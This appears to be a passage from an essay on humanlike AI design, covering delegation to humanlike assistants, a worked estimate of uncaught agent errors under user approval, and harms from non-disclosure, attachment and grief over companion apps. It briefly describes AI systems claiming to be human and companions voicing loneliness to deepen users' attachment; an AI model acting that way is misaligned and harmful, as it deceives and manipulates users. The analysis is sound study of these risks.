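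In an earlier study by Moussawi and Benbunan-Fich, described by Akbulut and colleagues, voice assistants that spoke with humanlike fluency seemed more intelligent and competent, which made people more willing to give them tasks. In an experiment by Goetz and colleagues, people preferred humanlike robots for jobs that required more social skill. Both results fit the idea that people delegate to whatever seems able to do the job, and that human features are one sign of ability. Human features can also discourage delegation, as when humanlike robots in healthcare make patients feel ashamed and reluctant to share important information.

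Approval is harder to compare with taking advice because an agent may act many times. Suppose it takes *n* steps, each step has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the user catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one wrong action gets through is:

1 − (1 − *p* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

If an agent takes 50 steps with a 1% chance of error at each, and the user catches half of the errors, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is 22%. If a friendly manner made the user slightly less alert, so that they caught 45%, that chance would rise to 24%. Halving the agent's error rate would lower it from 22% to 12%. Small changes in vigilance add up over a long task, but accuracy matters much more in this example.

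Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Feng and colleagues (2024) and by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) as evidence that adding friction, or letting users choose which steps to delegate, changes how people rely on AI in multi-step tasks. These measures control what the agent may do, and they would work the same way whether or not the agent had a face. The small effects of humanlike design on advice may not carry over to agents. People might approve actions out of habit, regardless of the agent's manner, or they might become less watchful with an agent that has felt like a colleague for months.

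### Deception and attachment

Restrictions on humanlike design could be justified by other risks even if they never changed whether anyone followed AI advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the risk that people put too much faith in what AI knows from several others, including misplaced attachment, loss of autonomy and confusion about who is responsible for an AI's actions.

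Akbulut and colleagues argue that failing to tell people they are talking to an AI harms them even if their decisions are no worse, because they are deciding with an incomplete picture of who or what they are dealing with. This argument supports requiring disclosure and banning chatbots from claiming to be human, but not banning pleasant voices.

They also suggest that disclosure may reduce overreliance, citing an experiment in which people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as AI-generated. That effect is less certain, because people in the South Korean experiment conformed slightly more to opinions with AI labels than to the same opinions with human names.

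The argument from attachment is that people who come to care about an AI may reveal private information to a company, feel guilty about neglecting the AI's supposed needs, or give up time with friends. This can happen even if they never ask the AI for advice. The features most likely to cause these harms are statements such as "I feel lonely when you're not around", which Akbulut and colleagues list among humanlike features. A developer can remove such statements without changing the assistant's name or voice.

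The concern about manipulation is partly about advice. Akbulut and colleagues warn that people may defer decisions to a companion they love, which would be a form of overreliance, so this claim would need the same evidence. The concern about grief doesn't depend on that evidence. When the company behind the companion app Replika introduced safety measures that made its companions colder, users reported feeling "heartbroken" and compared the change to losing a loved one. Attachment is therefore a reason to be careful both in building such companions and in restricting them, since suddenly changing existing products would cause the kind of loss that a limit on new ones would prevent.
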